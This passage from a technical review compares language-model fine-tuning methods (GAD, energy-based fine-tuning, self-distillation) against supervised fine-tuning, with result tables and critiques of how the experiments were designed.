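GAD doesn't seem to have beaten SFT by imitating GPT-5-Chat more closely. On the main test set, GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's averaged 319 after SFT and 439 after GAD. The Qwen model's wording also overlapped less with GPT-5-Chat's after GAD than after SFT. The GAD version scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat itself, 52.1 against 51.7. The judge may have scored longer answers higher. Chi and colleagues also sampled from the SFT and GAD models only at a temperature of 0.8. This is a serious gap because a toy experiment in the same paper shows GAD concentrating on a few kinds of output.

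Two other recent papers extend the adversarial approach. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stabilises GAD's reward by keeping earlier comparisons, much as the original SPIN code keeps older samples. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains reasoning models from expert demonstrations and reports better results on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry than other methods that have no answer checker.

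A better candidate for what SPIN was meant to achieve is energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced. EBFT samples several short continuations of the same text and passes them, along with the real one, through a frozen copy of the starting model. This turns each continuation ŷ into a list of numbers, φ(ŷ). Its reward is

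> r(ŷ) = 2 · φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 · average of φ(ŷ)·φ(ŷ′) over the other samples ŷ′

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration y, and the second penalizes similarity among the samples. Together they bring the average features of the samples closer to those of the demonstrations. If any two different distributions have different average features, only p_data is optimal, as with SFT.

Each method ran for two epochs on the same data. The coding model was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the translation model was Llama-3.2-1B, each with 100,000 examples.

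| Measure | Before training | SFT | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: held-out loss | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 |
| Coding: accuracy at temperature 0 | 48.4% | 48.3% | 54.8% |
| Coding: at least one of 16 samples correct | 71.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Translation: held-out loss | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 |
| Translation: quality (COMET) at temperature 0 | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 |

EBFT gave held-out demonstrations a higher likelihood than SFT did. No SPIN study has shown this for self-play. EBFT also beat SFT at temperature 0, where SFT can't benefit from a lower temperature, so a less varied output distribution can't explain the coding gain. The result with 16 samples is also evidence against a serious loss of diversity.

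The SFT baseline may still have been undertrained. Its held-out coding loss was 0.301 after one epoch and 0.289 after two, so it was probably still falling. Jelassi and colleagues explain EBFT's lower loss by showing that its objective approximates SFT's near p_data, but this only explains why EBFT lowers the loss at all, not why it lowers it more than SFT does. EBFT's main version usually adds some SFT loss, but the coding loss fell to about 0.25 even without it. On a third dataset, of raw code, the two methods had almost the same held-out loss (0.499 and 0.501), yet EBFT still led by 4.4 points in accuracy at temperature 0, so its accuracy gain doesn't depend entirely on lower held-out loss.

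Self-distillation changes the target but gives a cleaner test of whether training on the model's own samples helps. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a copy of the model sees the demonstration in its prompt and acts as a teacher. The model then generates its own samples and learns from the teacher's probabilities on them. On a tool-use task, this beat both SFT on the teacher's responses and ordinary distillation from a fixed set of those responses. All three methods used the same teacher, so training on the model's own samples seems to have helped. But Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also beat SFT with such a teacher while training only on the tokens of the demonstrations, so the teacher is useful even without the model's own samples.

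### Gains, targets and the role of samples

As with the modified versions of SPIN, neither keeping p_data as the target nor using the model's own samples predicts the size of the gain.

| Method | Uses the model's own samples | Exact target | Lead over SFT with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRFT | Yes | p_data | 0.1 to 0.2 points on Pythia after two epochs |
| IQ-Learn with a penalty | Not in the main version | Flatter than p_data | 2.3 BLEU points on translation |
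| DFT | Yes, with an "unhelpful" prompt | p_data at τ = 1 | 1.1 points over seven tests |
| GAD | Yes | p_data, apart from a small KL penalty | 0.5 to 1.6 points from GPT-4o |
| EBFT | Yes | p_data, with rich enough features | 6.5 points in coding accuracy |

EBFT has the strongest evidence of reaching SFT's own target more effectively, since it leads on both held-out likelihood and accuracy. Unlike SPIN, it samples throughout training, compares several continuations at once and computes its reward from fixed features instead of the model's own log-ratios. These differences could matter. A fair next test would run SFT until its held-out loss stops falling, then compare it with SPIN and EBFT on the same demonstrations.
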